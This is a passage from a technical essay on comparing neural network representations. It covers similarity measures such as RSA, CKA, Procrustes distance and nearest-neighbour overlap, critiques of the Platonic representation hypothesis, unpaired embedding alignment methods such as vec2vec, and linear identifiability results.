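Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models, although nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which channel of a recording. Their solution, known as RSA, is close to Laakso and Cottrell's:

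RSA = the correlation, over all pairs of inputs i and j, between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the rows for input i, and d is a distance of the researcher's choice.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is the de facto standard in machine learning according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. Its formula is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. An equivalent version is easier to interpret. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are n-by-n tables that hold, for every two inputs, the inner product of the responses, a number that is large when both responses are long and point the same way. Then

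CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap.

Procrustes distance measures how badly one cloud of points fits onto the other after the best possible rotation or reflection. With X and Y rescaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1,

(Procrustes distance)² = the minimum over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2 − 2s,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections and s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions. If one layer has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference. A low distance means a high similarity.

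Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, compares only the company that each input keeps:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |Nˣ(i) ∩ Nʸ(i)| / k,

where Nˣ(i) is the set of k inputs whose responses in the first network lie nearest to its response to input i, and Nʸ(i) is the corresponding set in the second. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that an input shares three of its ten nearest neighbours across the two networks on average.

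| Measure | Changes to the activations that do not affect it | What a high similarity leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance, ordinary correlation) | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, and any change that adds the same amount to every distance | Whether the two arrangements have the same shape |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | Whether the networks agree on features that vary only a little |
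| Procrustes distance | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | Whether later layers use matching directions for the same purpose |
| mKNN | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, and any distortion that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | How far apart groups of inputs lie, and in what arrangement |

Two sets of points can have very different shapes even when their pairwise distances are perfectly correlated. For example, three points with pairwise distances of 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line, while three points with pairwise distances of 11, 12 and 13 form a nearly equilateral triangle. Such an extreme case is unlikely with hundreds of inputs, but the same principle applies.

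Suppose two networks each have one strong feature and one weak feature. The strong features respond identically to every input. The weak features vary a third as much and are unrelated to each other and to the strong ones. Linear CKA is then 3⁴/(3⁴ + 1⁴) = 81/82, or about 0.99. The Procrustes distance is about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.41, which makes the disagreement easier to notice. If the weak feature in one network were labeled "deception", a CKA of 0.99 would be no reason to expect a matching feature in the other.

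All four measures ignore rotations, so they don't depend on which units do what. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons but captures the information that a linear decoder could extract from them. Researchers often want this, because two networks may spread the same information over different units. But none of the measures identifies the property of the inputs that makes two responses close.

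### Inputs that hide a difference

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, constructed two systems that respond to different properties of their inputs but still get a high similarity score. Each input was a point in a plane, and the points formed four clusters: birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles. In one system, the similarity between the representations of two inputs x and x′ was exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the distance between the inputs (σ sets the scale). In the other, it was the cosine of the angle between the inputs, x·x′/(‖x‖‖x′‖), which depends only on their directions from the origin.

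For birds and bicycles, the two systems' similarities correlated strongly. For dogs and aeroplanes the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

Some made-up coordinates show how this can happen. If the birds are at (1, 4) and the bicycles at (4, 1), the clusters are √18 apart and their cosine is 8/17, about 0.47, so both systems separate them. If the dogs are at (1, 1) and the aeroplanes at (4, 4), the clusters are also √18 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1 and the second system can't tell them apart.

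Dujmović and colleagues call the misleadingly high score a "mimic effect". They were criticising studies that inferred from high RSA scores that deep networks and the visual cortex work in similar ways. The effect also undermines inferences about content, since a researcher who tested only birds and bicycles would think both systems tracked the same property. She can avoid this mistake by including inputs that have one property without the other, but only if she has thought of both.

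### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models given pictures with language models given the pictures' captions. They reported that as the models grow, the distances between items in the two kinds of model become more alike. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's concept of an ideal reality. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) introduced the hypothesis to general readers with the question of whether all AI models represent "cat" in the same way.

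*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations are no more similar.

One reason is the width of the layers. If X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared covariances between their columns have an expected sum of pq/(n − 1), which grows as the layers get wider. Linear CKA therefore has a positive baseline that depends on the ratio of units to inputs.

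Model depth can also inflate the similarity score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that makes 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the rows of Y, so that almost every caption went with the wrong picture. They repeated the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best pair of layers, and took as their threshold c a score that chance would exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

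max(0, (score − c)/(1 − c)).

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for instance, becomes 0.125.

They then repeated the earlier comparison with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they checked how closely the score followed the language models' ranking by capability:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
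|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour trend needed almost no correction, because the chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), here 10/1,023 or about 1 per cent, however wide the layers are. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances, they found no agreement above chance. More capable models therefore shared more of their nearest neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours did not match more closely. Gröger and colleagues named this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry would also share their neighbours. The calibrated results leave little evidence of convergence in overall geometry, but they do not rule it out, since the correlations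 of 0.45 and 0.39 are above zero.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on numerical values. The paper therefore uses a measure that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which joins all n points into one network using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length, and counts the links that the two trees share. On the same 204 combinations, the overlap between trees was always above chance, generally grew with the models' capacity, and closely tracked mKNN (rank correlation 0.968).

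They concluded that convergence extends to the global arrangement of the points, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the new measure partly counts the same neighbours as mKNN. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

You and colleagues then required shared links and neighbours to agree in length as well. They gave each one the weight

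w = exp(−|log Dˣ − log Dʸ|/τ),

where Dˣ and Dʸ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and a smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, w is about 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The following table shows how much of the agreement remained.

| τ | Share remaining for neighbours | Share remaining for tree links |
|---|---|---|
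| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as τ shrinks, because a smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more heavily. They also rose less clearly with the models' capacity, which is more informative. You et al. found the same pattern for videos and text, and describe it as convergence in "structure" but much less in "geometry". But a distance is also a relation between points, so both are formal structures, and the models share the weaker one more reliably than the stronger one.

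Other work disputes the trend itself. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend levels off for recent language models, and that richer captions do not close the gap between vision and language. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the trend continues for newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative, but a vision model and a language model remain much less similar than two models of the same kind. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map brings existing vision and language representations into agreement. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become.

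*Back into Plato's Cave* gives an example of how the two models can disagree. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest match was a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest match for the caption described the same model of car, whatever its pose. If each car appears only once in the test set, this difference can't show up, and the two models may seem to measure similarity between cars in the same way.

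### Networks that have learned nothing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and repeated the comparison with untrained versions whose weights were still random. The untrained models were more alike:

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
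| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The models have more units per layer than there are problems (800), so their width probably inflates the CKA scores. Width cannot explain the nearest-neighbour scores, whose chance level is 5/799, or less than 1 per cent.

A model with random weights has not learned any concepts, so a score of 0.864 is no evidence of shared concepts unless something else rules out whatever explains the similarity in untrained models. Usama and Chang attribute that similarity to the models' shared architecture. The inputs probably contribute too, because almost any network of this kind will respond similarly to two problems that share most of their words, whatever its weights.

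Researchers need a shuffled baseline to rule out chance and an untrained baseline to rule out similarity that requires no learning. Shuffling the inputs cannot do both, because the agreement between untrained models would also disappear if the inputs were paired incorrectly. The untrained baseline probably matters less for pictures and captions, because a picture's pixels have little surface similarity to its caption's words, and random weights would not explain why agreement about neighbours grows with capability.

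Usama and Chang also found that similar activations need not lead to similar behaviour. In the middle layers, linear CKA was 0.906 on problems where two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different answers. They divided each model at the first layer from which a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

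### Shared inputs as an anchor

All four measures require the rows of X to be paired with the rows of Y. This pairing comes from the shared inputs, not from either network's activations. The inputs serve as an anchor, something outside the structure that ties elements of two networks to the same thing.

The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues makes the anchor's contribution visible. Shuffling the rows of Y leaves every point of the activation space where it was. The distances, the clusters and the overall shape are the same as before, and the two clouds of points are exactly as isomorphic as they were. Yet the score drops to the level of chance. A measure of structure alone could not change, because a structure stays the same when someone lists its elements in a different order. A high score on one of these measures is therefore never evidence from structure alone. (Methods that align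 two networks without pairs have to find the matching themselves.)

Comparing activations on shared inputs gives stronger evidence than a bare isomorphism, because Newman's construction cannot reassign states that the researcher has already paired by input. If two networks are shown the same thousand photographs, a high calibrated score means that many of the photographs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. This would rarely happen by chance, and it rules out any interpretation in which one network's activations don't depend on the photographs.

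How much a comparison on shared inputs can establish depends on what makes two inputs the same. Two language models reading the same sentence receive the same words. A picture and its caption are encoded as unrelated numbers, and they are paired because a person wrote the caption for the picture. Laakso and Cottrell gave their networks different encodings of the same items, so the encodings were connected only by the experimenters' knowledge of which item each one represented.

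This knowledge matters for the months and pitches networks. A researcher who pairs the two networks' states when their inputs are the same list of numbers will get a perfect score on every measure, even though one input stands for a month and the other for a note. A researcher who pairs states only when their inputs stand for the same thing will have no pairs from which to calculate a score.

A perfect score does not show that the pairing is correct, either. Suppose both networks place their twelve elements evenly around a circle. The pairing that matches August with G gets a perfect score. So does the pairing that shifts every month to the next note, which matches August with G sharp, and the one that reverses the order of the notes, which matches August with F. Each of the 24 symmetries of the twelve points gives a pairing with a perfect score. A pairing that preserves addition but not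 neighbours, however, can have a linear CKA of zero.

### Whether alignment leaves content open

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) criticizes the inference from similar activations to claims about what models represent. Landau and Keren accept that engineers may call any useful internal encoding a representation, but they object when researchers use convergence between models as evidence that the models are recovering the structure of a single reality.

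Landau and Keren start from the fact that alignment measures record only covariation. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the light that dogs reflect, and perhaps to a horse in bad light. Covariation does not determine which of these the state represents, a difficulty that Fodor called the disjunction problem. If two models respond in the same way to all of these causes, they will align perfectly, whatever their states represent. They conclude that the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To go further, researchers would have to determine which parts of a model carry content, how those parts contribute to its successes and failures, and how later parts use them.

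The argument holds for the question of what a state represents, but one of its examples fails. Landau and Keren say Gröger and colleagues proved that spurious correlations between activations and target properties multiply as models grow, and they see this as a practical case of the disjunction problem. Gröger and colleagues actually compared two models' activations with each other, not with target properties. They also corrected for chance agreement, which becomes less of a problem with more data, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data and perfect correlations.

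Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can now cite a theorem for their claim about a single reality. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that separately trained networks of this kind reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict one world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. The theorem would explain convergence when these conditions are met, but it doesn't show that convergence implies one world. The proof relies on the two training problems being "one problem written in different coordinate systems", which is also true of the months and the pitches.

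Alignment still bears on whether two networks share a concept, despite Landau and Keren's argument. People can know that two thermometers of the same make measure the same thing without having settled how to describe it. Likewise, two networks have the same content if they match in everything that the correct theory of content counts as relevant, even if nobody can yet say what that content is. Williams and colleagues list several relations that might give a network's states their content. The measures in this section cover the network's relation to its inputs and the relations among its own states, but not its relations to its outputs or its training examples. The models that Usama and Chang studied had similar activations even on problems that they answered differently, so researchers have to compare separately what each network does with its states.

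## Aligning two networks without shared inputs

Some methods compare two networks without paired inputs. They take a set of unlabelled points from each network, where each point is an internal state, and match the points by how they are arranged within each set. When such a method succeeds, it has found corresponding states from structure alone. This is the strongest empirical evidence for the view that structure can determine meaning.

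### Matching triangles

The corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 can be matched with the corners of an unlabelled copy in six ways, but only one preserves all the distances. If the sides are 4, 4 and 5, two matches preserve them, because the two equal sides can change places. If all three sides are equal, all six do. The distances therefore close the internal gap (the question of which element plays which role) only for the 3-4-5 triangle.

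The external gap remains for all of them, because other things also lie 3, 4 and 5 apart. January, April and August are 3, 4 and 5 months apart, and the notes C, D sharp and G are 3, 4 and 5 semitones apart, if we count the shorter way around the year and around the twelve notes. Only one match preserves these distances. It pairs January with C, April with D sharp and August with G, but that doesn't make January and C the same thing.

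The distances in two real networks never agree exactly, so a method has to look for the best match. Suppose we score each match by adding up the squared differences between corresponding sides. For the 3-4-5 triangle, the correct match scores 0 and the other five score 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8. For a triangle with sides of 3.9, 4 and 4.1, the wrong matches score between 0.02 and 0.08, and a small error in the distances could give one of them the lowest score. A rearrangement that changes the distances this little is a near-symmetry, and in practice it leaves the internal gap open just as a true symmetry does.

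### How alignment without pairs works

One approach is to train a map that makes the first network's cloud of points look like the second's. A separate network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish mapped points from points in the second cloud, and the map improves until the discriminator does no better than chance. The two clouds then have the same distribution, but individual points may still be in the wrong places. For example, if twelve notes are evenly spaced around a circle, moving every note up by one produces the same cloud.

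Cycle consistency adds a map in the opposite direction and requires that a point sent across and back returns to where it started. This excludes maps that merge different points. It doesn't exclude a map that shifts every note up by one, because a return map that shifts every note down by one reverses it.

The maps must also preserve the distances between points, or their inner products, which excludes most ways of shuffling a cloud. If two different maps meet all the requirements exactly, applying one and then the inverse of the other gives a symmetry of the first cloud. So the correct map is unique only if the cloud has no symmetries, as with the triangles.

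*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves that certain networks reach the same representation up to a rotation, and also considers how to find that rotation. The proof covers networks whose activations are whitened, meaning that they have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Rotating a whitened cloud of activations leaves it whitened, so means, variances and correlations can't be used to identify the correct rotation. In k dimensions, k suitable pairs of activations determine it, where each pair comes from giving both networks the same input. Without pairs, a method has to rely on finer irregularities in the cloud's shape. Whitening can remove those too. For example, it turns a 3-4-5 triangle into an equilateral one. A cloud with many more points than dimensions usually keeps some of its irregularities.

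Gromov-Wasserstein alignment skips the map and compares the two tables of distances directly. It looks for a transport plan T, a table in which Tᵢⱼ is the share of item i in the first collection that goes to item j in the second, and chooses the plan that minimises

Σ (Dˣᵢₖ − Dʸⱼₗ)² · Tᵢⱼ · Tₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l, Dˣᵢₖ is the distance between items i and k in the first collection, and Dʸⱼₗ is the distance between items j and l in the second. If every item goes to a single partner, this is the score we used for the triangles, apart from a constant factor.

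Finding the minimum is hard because even twenty items can be matched one-to-one in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Researchers usually run an approximate search many times and keep the plan with the lowest objective value. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) does this to compare people's emotional responses with those of language models that can process video.

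Aligning two similarity structures without labels is a more demanding test than correlating their distances. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) reports that the similarities people see between colours correlate reasonably well with those in standard mathematical models of colour, but that the method could not align the two without labels.

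### Translating words

Researchers first tried this with word embeddings, which are vectors that a model assigns to words based on the words that tend to appear near them. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a linear map fitted with a small dictionary could carry the word vectors of one language to those of their translations in another. In 2017, Alexis Conneau and colleagues aligned two languages without a dictionary. They trained a rotation against a discriminator, built a provisional dictionary from words that ended up as each other's nearest neighbours, and used it to improve the rotation.

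A year later, Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić tested the method on harder cases. It did much worse when they paired English with languages such as Finnish and Estonian, whose words take many more forms, or when the texts in the two languages came from different subject areas. Starting from words spelled the same in both languages made the method more reliable, but it then depended on those words as anchors.

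*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares complete language models, each trained on only one language, and finds that their geometry is more similar when the languages are more closely related, though it measures this on pairs of translated sentences.

Finnish speakers live in the same world as English speakers and have words for most of the same things. The failure on Finnish therefore shows that two spaces can share much of their content without their structures being similar enough for this method to match.

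### Translating whole texts

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and vectors from two such models generally aren't directly comparable. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, set out to translate between them without using pairs of vectors from the same text. They conjectured that models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective share a structure that makes this translation possible, and called this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

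The vec2vec method combines a discriminator, cycle consistency and the preservation of inner products. It was applied to five text models with 109 to 278 million parameters. Three of these (E5, GTE and Stella) use the BERT architecture, while GTR uses T5 and Granite uses RoBERTa. For each pair of models, one embedded a million passages and the other embedded a million different passages, all from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia.

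To test a translator, they passed new texts through both models and checked whether each translated vector was closer to the second model's vector for the same text than to its vectors for any other text. There were 8,192 candidate vectors each for Natural Questions and medical records, and 800 for tweets. The ranges in the table cover all directions of translation.

| Texts | BERT models, no translation | BERT models, translated | Other combinations, translated |
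|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99–100% | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 89–100% | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 59–100% | 46–100% | 1–60% |

The BERT models' vectors were already compatible, so they did not need a translator. The results in the last column matter most, because those combinations scored about 0 per cent without translation. On medical records, which differ most from the training passages, even the weakest result was better than chance. In translation from E5 to GTR, the correct record ranked first only 1 per cent of the time, but its average rank was 1,030, compared with about 4,096 for guessing.

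Results were also weaker for CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, with between 0 and 72 per cent correct. From GTE to GTR, accuracy was 91 per cent with the full method and 0 per cent when either cycle consistency or the preservation of inner products was removed. This fits the argument that matching distributions is not enough, but accuracy also fell to 0 when the training settings were not tuned, so fragile training may be part of the explanation. When Jha and colleagues trained fifteen translators between unrelated models from different random starting points, only three reached 80 per cent. Their main results come from the best of several runs.

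Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran vec2vec on Natural Questions and reported averages instead of best runs. They measured the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the correct one does. Vec2vec averaged 0.41, where 0 is a perfect translation and 0.5 is guessing.

Simpler methods have reproduced the finding itself much more reliably. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the discriminator with these steps:

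1. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Match the 20 centres of one model with the 20 centres of the other, so that the similarities among them agree as well as possible.
3. Repeat this 30 times, and describe every text by its similarity to the matched centres.
4. Pair each text with the average of the texts in the other collection whose descriptions are most similar, and fit a rotation to these pairs.
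5. Apply the rotation, pair the texts again by their nearest neighbours, refit, and continue.

Dar used about 26,000 sentences per model, and 96 to 100 per cent of the matches were correct in all twenty directions. The method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It sometimes settled on a worse solution for GTR and GTE, though about 90 per cent of the matches were still correct. In the tests by Schnaus and colleagues, mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003 and their own method averaged 0.0000.

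Dar's final map is close to a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a simple linear map can succeed only if the two spaces are already similar, while a complicated map might impose the similarity. For these text models, the two clouds have nearly the same shape, and that shape is irregular enough for a researcher to work out which points correspond. This closes the internal gap, at least for texts like those in Natural Questions.

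### Translating between pictures and captions

Pictures and captions are harder to align. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) showed that pairwise similarities alone could match some pictures with language, but left matching large collections as an open problem. Schnaus and colleagues then aligned seven vision models with three language models, using COCO images and captions chosen so that no image in one collection had its caption in the other.

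On average, 15.4 per cent of captions ranked above the correct one, which would be about 770 in a set of 5,000. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with their captions, the figure was 0.06 per cent. The alignment still sorted small pictures into ten categories with 47.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Broad groups such as animals and vehicles ended up in the right places even when individual pictures did not, so two networks can be aligned on categories without being aligned on the items within them.

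A failed alignment is also hard to recognise. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Pairwise to Collective* that the quantity the method maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong, as one would expect with near-symmetries. They tested the same kind of alignment in 105 runs on COCO, and 68 failed, meaning that more than 5 per cent of captions ranked above the correct one.

The remedy was to run all the vision models on the same pictures and all the language models on the same texts, combine each group into one space, and align the two combined spaces without pairing any picture with a caption. None of the 105 runs then failed, and the average fell from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent. A likely explanation is that each model distorts the distances in its own way, and combining the models cancels some of the distortion that had hidden the correct match. In support of this, the combined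 spaces had a linear CKA of 0.73, while individual models scored between 0.48 and 0.68.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that the approach also works between people. It used rotations, found without paired examples, to translate between embeddings of different people's brain activity recorded while they looked at natural images.

### Whether a match also settles the subject

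A match between unrelated things is easy to find when each has only three points, but 8,192 texts have more than 33 million pairwise distances, and two unrelated collections would almost never agree on them by accident. Newman's construction cannot produce the agreement either, because researchers measured the distances on both sides. So when two large clouds of points match closely, something must have given them the same shape.

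The obvious explanation is that both models learned from text about the same world. This makes a successful translation evidence about the external gap, unlike a match between two triangles. But models can also agree because they have similar architectures or began from similar weights, which may be part of why the three BERT models needed no translator. Two different subjects can also have the same structure, as the months and the pitches do, and no amount of data about adding months or semitones would break the match.

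Putnam's example of cats and cherries supports the same conclusion for ordinary language. People who meant cat* by "cat" and mat* by "mat" would write "A cat is on a mat" in exactly the same circumstances as we do. A model trained on their sentences could be identical to one trained on ours, and no comparison of the two spaces would reveal a difference in reference.

Before the alignment begins, researchers also supply knowledge that links the two collections as wholes, much as an anchor links single elements. Jha and colleagues assume that someone who obtains a database of unknown vectors knows at least that they come from text, and in which language. In their experiments, both collections came from Natural Questions. Dar explicitly assumes that the sentences behind both collections come from a single distribution.

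Schnaus and colleagues tested the method without a hidden one-to-one pairing between images and captions by aligning COCO images with captions from another dataset. The average error rose from 15.4 to 23.6 per cent, mostly because of one way of computing the text vectors. The method therefore does not depend on such a pairing. But both datasets still consist of photographs or their descriptions, and Schnaus and colleagues expect more difficulty with ordinary web text, much of which doesn't describe anything visible.

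A defender of structure could fairly reply that such general knowledge is easy to come by. Anyone who studies two language models already knows that both learned from human writing, and wants to find out which of their states correspond. Structure helps a great deal with that. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of company emails into the space of a model they knew and then reconstructed text from them. In the best case, another language model judged that 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. The researchers knew little more about the vectors than that they came from English text, but they could recover that one email concerned an expense report.

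The reply is weaker when nobody knows what a collection is about. Every accuracy reported here comes from checking the matches against pairs that the researchers had held back. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. As a partial substitute, Yin and colleagues align many other pairs of models separately and check whether they get the same matches. On COCO, this detected failed alignments. But it could not detect that two collections are about different subjects. If the structures of the months and the pitches allowed only one match, aligning any model of the months with any model of the pitches would pair August with G.

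## Matching features between networks

Aligning two clouds of points matches whole activation states, but researchers hope to transfer labels for single features from one model to another. To find the counterpart of a "deception" feature, they need a rule for when a direction in one activation space corresponds to a direction in the other. Most researchers look for a linear map between the two spaces.

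### Why a linear map

The coordinates of an activation space are partly arbitrary. Suppose a later layer depends on the state x only through weighted sums Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. If we replace every state x by Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and W by WA⁻¹, the later layer receives the same numbers, because WA⁻¹Ax = Wx, and the network's outputs stay the same. Two networks that differ only in this way carry out the same computation, so it would be odd to say that they have different features.

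An invertible linear map A also preserves everything that a linear probe can read. If a probe with weights w works on the first network, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same readings on the second. A direction v that someone adds to the state instead becomes Av. The two rules coincide when A is a rotation or a reflection. Otherwise, a researcher has to know whether she is translating a direction used to read the state or one used to change it.

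A more flexible map would make the standard too easy to meet. For any two sets of distinct states of the same size, some function maps one onto the other, much as in Newman's construction. Even a linear map can do this when there are few inputs. The months network receives its twelve elements as one-hot vectors, and a matrix can send those to any twelve points, since each column of the matrix is the point where one element lands. Researchers therefore need to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others.

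But a linear map can change distances, as it did with the whitened triangle, so two networks can match by this standard and still differ in which inputs they place closest together.

### Equal outputs over the same labels

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in a large family of networks, equal outputs leave room for no other difference than a linear map. The networks in this family choose among labels y by the rule

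p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the state of the last layer on input x, g(y) is a vector that the network has learned for label y, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Both vectors have M entries. The rule, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Many image classifiers use it, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next words or word fragments.

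Suppose that networks 1 and 2 give every label the same probability on every input. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Divide the probability of one label, a, by that of another, b. The sum cancels, which leaves p(a|x)/p(b|x) = exp(f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))).
2. The two networks have equal probabilities and therefore equal ratios. Taking logarithms gives f₁(x)·(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(a) − g₂(b)).
3. Do this for M different pairs of labels, and collect the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of two matrices, L₁ and L₂. The M equations become L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
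4. If both matrices are invertible, then f₁(x) = Af₂(x) with A = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ, and A is the same for every input.

Statisticians call this kind of result identifiability because the evidence (here, the outputs) determines one answer up to a stated class of transformations. Step 4 requires the labels to be varied enough, so there must be at least M + 1 of them. Language models easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 labels and roughly a thousand dimensions in its last layer.

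For example, suppose there are three labels and two dimensions, and network 1 has the label vectors g(a) = (0, 0), g(b) = (1, 0) and g(c) = (0, 1). Write r for the logarithm of p(b|x)/p(a|x) and s for the logarithm of p(c|x)/p(a|x). By step 1, the state of network 1 is (r, s). If network 2 has the label vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), its state is (r/2, s − r/2), which contains the same two numbers in different coordinates.

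So under these conditions, the last layer holds the same information as the output probabilities. A researcher who finds that two models' last layers are related by a linear map learns little that she couldn't have learned from their outputs. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

Step 2 of the proof compares the two networks' scores for label a on input x, so someone must already have decided which output of network 2 is label a and which input is x. The months and pitches networks raise the same problem as they did with shared inputs. They match perfectly if a researcher pairs their outputs by position, but the proof can't begin if she pairs them by what they stand for.

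The correct linear map also depends on the labels. If both networks give the correct answer the same high probability and divide the rest equally among the eleven wrong answers, the researcher could pair element k of one network with element 7k of the other, in both the inputs and the outputs, and the probabilities would still agree. Under the theorem, each of the four automorphisms of addition modulo 12 would give a different map. This is less of a worry for language models, because the labels are words that people already use in both cases. But the shared meaning then comes from the words, and the theorem does not establish it.

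### Nearly equal outputs

Two real networks never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations, and proved that they need not. They measured the difference in outputs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average over inputs of

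Σ p(y|x) · ln(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)),

where the sum runs over the labels and p and p′ are the two networks' probabilities. It is zero when the outputs are identical.

Their counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. The first network's label vectors lie around a circle of radius ρ, and the state for each input points most nearly towards its correct label. The second network is built the same way, but its labels are in a different order around the circle, and each group of states moves with its label. As ρ increases, both networks give the correct label a probability closer to 1, so their outputs converge, while the states stay where they were. The table below gives some values from a simulation. The mean canonical correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the states exactly and close to 0 if the states have no linear relation.

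| Length of label vectors (ρ) | Divergence between outputs | Mean canonical correlation of states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The unlikely labels explain this. Suppose that on a picture of a truck, one network gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. This adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The linear map therefore depends on how the networks rank labels to which both assign almost no probability.

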